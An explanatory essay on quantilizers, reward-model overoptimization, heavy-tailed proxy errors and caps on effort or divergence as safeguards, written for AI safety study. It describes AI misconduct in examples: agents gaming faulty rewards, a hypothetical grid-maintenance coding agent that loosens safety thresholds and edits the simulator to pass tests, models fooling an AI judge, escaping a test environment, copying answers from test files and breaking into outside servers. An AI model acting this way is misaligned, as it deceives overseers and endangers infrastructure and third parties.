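Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer that optimizes only partially. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, the quantilizer starts from a baseline distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to their baseline probabilities. With *q* = 1 it imitates the baseline, and as *q* shrinks it approaches an agent that always takes the best action.

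Write D(*a*) for the baseline's probability of action *a*, and Q(*a*) for the quantilizer's. Actions below the cutoff get probability zero. Those above it get D(*a*) / *q*, because the agent has to rescale a slice of size *q* to add up to one. So no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely, a step that Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states as a lemma. If every action has some hidden cost *c*(*a*) that is never negative, then

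expected cost = Σ Q(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ Σ (D(*a*) / *q*) *c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × the baseline's expected cost.

If one baseline action in a million causes a disaster, a quantilizer with *q* = 1/1,000 causes one at most once in a thousand decisions. The risk reaches that limit only if every disastrous action ranks in the top thousandth. If the ranking is unrelated to disasters, the risk stays at one in a million. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are disastrous, only that the baseline rarely takes them.

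The same bound applies to keeping the best of 1,000 draws from the baseline, so capping the effort of a blind search also caps its risk.

A limit on divergence is much weaker, because it limits only an average over actions, while the quantilizer limits how much likelier each action can become. This quantilizer diverges from its baseline by about 10 bits, but another policy within 10 bits of the same baseline could make the one-in-a-million disaster happen 55% of the time, as in the example of small departures over 200 steps.

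If no two actions tie in the ranking, halving *q* raises the average score by one bit but doubles the worst-case hidden harm. Suppose a user values each bit at 1 and the baseline's hidden harm averages 0.01. The best guarantee then comes from a *q* of about 1/144. Lowering *q* further to 1/1,000 would add 2.8 bits to the score and up to 8.6 to the hidden harm.

### What the guarantee assumes

The baseline must already be safe. If the baseline is an earlier model that deletes the only backup in 5% of tidying jobs, a quantilizer with *q* = 1/20 could delete the backup every time.

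The case for quantilizing also depends on a limit on hidden benefits. Carey splits an agent's performance into an explicit reward, which the agent can calculate, and an implicit one, which it can't. He assumes that the people demonstrating the task lose at most *k* on the implicit part, on average. If the implicit reward can never be positive, the quantilizer is guaranteed at least its explicit reward minus *k*/*q*, and no other strategy that departs as far from the demonstrations has a better guarantee. If implicit losses are limited but gains are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitating the demonstrations or maximizing the explicit reward. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee.

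Hidden benefits matter because they can cancel out hidden losses in the baseline's average. Suppose one demonstrated action in a thousand has a hidden loss of 1,000 and another has a hidden gain of 1,000. The average is zero, so the demonstrations look harmless, but a quantilizer with *q* = 1/1,000 might pick the losing action every time.

The bound also covers only one decision. An agent that quantilizes each step separately can multiply a risk by 1/*q* at every step, so with *q* = 1/2 a one-in-a-million event could become certain after 20 steps. MIRI's post notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The alternative is to quantilize over whole runs, which requires a baseline for whole runs. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version for multi-step decisions and gives an algorithm that is not fundamentally slower than ordinary optimization, but it assumes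 a finite set of states, and a busy company has far too many possible states to list.

MIRI's post also addresses the worry that a cautious agent might build a reckless one. A quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under the baseline. That was a reasonable hope in 2015, but current agents often start helpers, so delegation would be common in a baseline drawn from their behavior.

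Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks with faulty rewards. The first rewarded a car for how far right it was between two hills, though the aim was to reach the finish line quickly. The second rewarded a hopping robot for how far it leaned forward, though the aim was to move along without falling. The third was a pinball game in which a player can score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer doesn't want. Agents that maximized the faulty reward gamed it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than those agents. But compared with plain imitation, the quantilizers did clearly better only on the hopping robot, at *q* = 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two tasks. The guarantee applied only to pinball. These quantilizers were networks trained to copy the best demonstrations, so they only approximated the quantilizers described in the theory.

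*When to use quantilization* says the method suits a real task only if doing modestly better than a human demonstrator is enough, and if everything important appears in either the stated goal or the demonstrations. It says "the jury is still out" on whether any important task qualifies. A reply in the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, also describes how to train a quantilizer as an open problem.

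### Limiting divergence while optimizing a proxy

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. The reward model is an imperfect proxy, so developers commonly penalize the language model for diverging from its version before this training.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as divergence grows. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of its judgments. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, either by best-of-*n*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, or by reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score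 kept rising.

Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score by *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* and *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning, where *d* is the square root of the divergence and α and β depend on the proxy. By these formulas, the gold score peaks and then falls, losing all its gains when the divergence reaches four times its value at the peak for best-of-*n*, and about seven times for reinforcement learning. They chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000, a divergence of 14.4 bits.

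Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-*n* both to improve the gold score and to lower it. Gao and colleagues conclude that one shouldn't use divergence to compare the amount of optimization between methods. Some changes to a model add divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior a great deal. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers compared them by results, using gold scores at equal *proxy* scores, but reinforcement learning still peaked at a higher gold score.

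In the main setup, the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. This result may depend on the training settings. The experiment also used a stand-in for people, and its GPT-3 models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for a known bias toward long answers didn't prevent the decline.

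### Rare and severe errors

The size of the proxy's worst errors matters as much as the divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a proxy's scores are heavy-tailed (extremely high scores are not very rare), a model can reach any average proxy score with arbitrarily little divergence.

For example, suppose the original model's chance of a proxy score above *x* is 1/*x*², for every *x* above 1, which gives an average score of 2. A second model behaves identically, except that one answer in 10,000 exploits an error and scores above a million. Its average proxy score is over 100, but its divergence from the original is only about 0.0025 bits. If the exploit scores above a billion, one answer in ten million produces the same gain, with a divergence of about 0.0000035 bits.

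Scoring each run separately would detect extreme answers that the average misses. The original model would produce an answer with a proxy score above a million once in 10¹² tries, so such an answer gets about 40 bits when answers are ranked by the proxy. But an evaluator who checks 100 runs has only about a 1% chance of seeing one.

When errors are light-tailed, meaning extreme errors are very rare, a small divergence allows only a small gain in the proxy. If the errors are also independent of true quality, relaxing the penalty can raise true quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues point out that the errors probably aren't independent in practice.

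Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts. Most of the scores looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for texts that one reward model rated highly. A model that gave the best of these in 1% of its answers would diverge by about 19 bits and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, too little to justify the divergence. These results cover only two reward models from around 2023, and Kwa and colleagues note that heavy tails are common in the real world and could appear in later sources of reward. Limiting the reward, for example to pass or fail, prevents this kind of failure, but an agent rewarded for profit or page views has no such limit.

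More recent papers look for something better than a penalty on divergence. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, notes that the best policy under such a penalty multiplies each output's original probability by an exponential function of its proxy score. If the original model is equally likely to produce two images, the policy therefore favors the one with the higher proxy score, even if it is the worse image. According to *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), the penalty significantly reduces reward gaming but also restricts useful changes. The paper proposes limiting the overall distribution of answers instead of each token.

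Other researchers look at how the network changes in training. The method in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training toward regions where small changes to the network barely affect the reward, because the reward model tends to be more accurate there. It did better than a divergence penalty in several experiments, including one where models otherwise learned to fool an AI judge. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats reward hacking as drift in the wrong direction, which limits on the size of each update don't address. Both papers compare their own methods with older ones, and both are about training, so they don't give an evaluator a way to measure a finished agent.

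### An argument for limited capability

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy make a broader argument about goals that depend only on outcomes in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). Their agent knows its environment well and maximizes a fixed proxy for what its designer wants. They set the threshold for catastrophe between two reference points. The first is the result of a policy that knows nothing about the goal or the environment, such as a robot with an untrained network, which falls over. The second is the result of a highly capable agent maximizing a random goal, which might rearrange the world beyond recognition. They expect the second result to be far worse.

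One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. An outcome score based on the number of outages would look excellent until the grid failed. The edits might take very few tokens, so a measure of effort might miss the danger too.

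They prove that a proxy can be safe for such an agent only if it carries at least D / *p* bits of information about the designer's preferences. Here D is a divergence that grows with the gap between the safety bar and the random-goal result, and *p* is the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome it aims for. If the safety bar is 0.5 and a random goal yields 0.001, D is about 4 bits. With *p* at one in a million, the proxy must carry at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is small compared with ordinary training data. With *p* at one in 10¹⁵, it must carry about 500 terabytes.

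The argument depends on how finely one divides up outcomes. Marklund and colleagues treat an outcome as one exact future, including every log entry and user request, and argue that almost no exact future is attainable. Their main theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes with the same value, but they get an equally small *p* for groups only by assuming that similar outcomes are attainable in the same circumstances. If "the grid keeps running safely" is one large group that a capable agent can nearly always reach, *p* is close to one and the bound is weak. Marklund and colleagues leave fuller treatments of generalization to future work.

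A theorem called Goldilocks' Law covers an agent that picks policies by weighing proxy reward against divergence from a uniform choice among the best uninformed policies. For any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy containing that much with which the agent does better than the uninformed policies at some level of optimization pressure. With too little pressure the agent adds almost nothing, and with too much it causes a catastrophe. The theorem shows that a useful middle range exists for some proxy, which may not be the one a designer has, and it doesn't locate that range. A designer would still have to raise the pressure gradually and notice when results start to get worse.

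In this model, danger comes from competence, and random behavior is safe. That fits an agent that needs skill to get its changes accepted, but not one that already has permission to delete a production database, where a single careless command can cause serious harm. Marklund and colleagues also assume that the proxy never changes, and suggest that agents that keep learning what people want might avoid the problem.

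### What a cap on effort can promise

A cap on effort rules out anything that takes more effort than the cap allows. An agent that has to stop after an hour can't spend a week probing a network. But the cap doesn't rule out harm that takes little effort, such as deleting a database, or work done by scripts and helpers that the meter doesn't count.

The risk bound for best-of-*n* holds because every draw comes from a known baseline. If an agent learns from each attempt, its later attempts no longer come from that baseline, so 1,000 attempts may multiply a risk by far more than 1,000.

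A new model also changes what a given amount of effort can do. Suppose testers give a model a budget of $10 per attempt to escape from a sealed test environment, and it fails 1,000 times. They can be fairly confident that its chance of success is below 0.3% per attempt. The next model may succeed on its first attempt for $2. Even for the same model, a price cut loosens a cap set in dollars. Testers therefore have to set a new effort cap for each model and whenever a model gets better tools.

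There is some evidence that a divergence cap carries over better from one model to another. Gao and colleagues optimized language models of two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against the same proxy, and the gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence. But they tested only two sizes, and the cap would have to change with the optimization method and the quality of the proxy.

### Before, during and after

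A warning is useful only if it comes in time. The table compares the measures as warnings and as limits.

| Measure | Earliest reading | What a cap rules out | Harm it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, steps or money | At any moment in the run | Long searches and long runs | One destructive command |
| How much likelier an action is than under the baseline | Before each action | Any risk above the cap times the baseline's risk | Harm that the baseline often does |
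| Total divergence from a reference policy | Before each action, as a running total | Frequent rare events, if the total is small | Rare, severe actions |
| Optimization power of the outcome | After the outcome, or earlier as a forecast | Nothing, unless the forecast is good | Harm that the ranking ignores |

Effort is the easiest of the four measures to read during a run, but it indicates little about harm. An evaluator can compare an action with a baseline after the agent proposes it and before it happens, which is the best time for a warning. This requires running a reference model alongside the agent and having access to the probabilities each model gives to its actions, which a company that rents its model may not have. Optimization power is the slowest to measure, because the outcome may not be clear for months. An evaluator can forecast the outcome earlier, but the forecast's accuracy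 depends on the evaluator's model of the world.

Another problem with rare harm is that many alarms will be false. Suppose one run in 10,000 does serious damage, and an alarm goes off in 90% of those runs and 1% of harmless ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred will then be real. That rate is tolerable if an alarm prompts a quick human review, but not if it stops the agent for a day.

Outcome and effort can be more informative together. If an agent gets a very improbable result using far fewer tokens than similar tasks usually need, it may have found a clever method, or it may have copied the answer from the test files. If it uses many tokens with no visible result, it may be stuck or doing something the evaluator isn't watching. Neither pattern is proof, but reviewers can use both to decide which trajectories to read first.

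Sometimes the outcome gives the first sign of trouble. For example, if an agent gets out of a security test and breaks into another company's servers, that company may notice before the testers do. The testers' token count would show how much work the agent had done, but not which systems it had entered.
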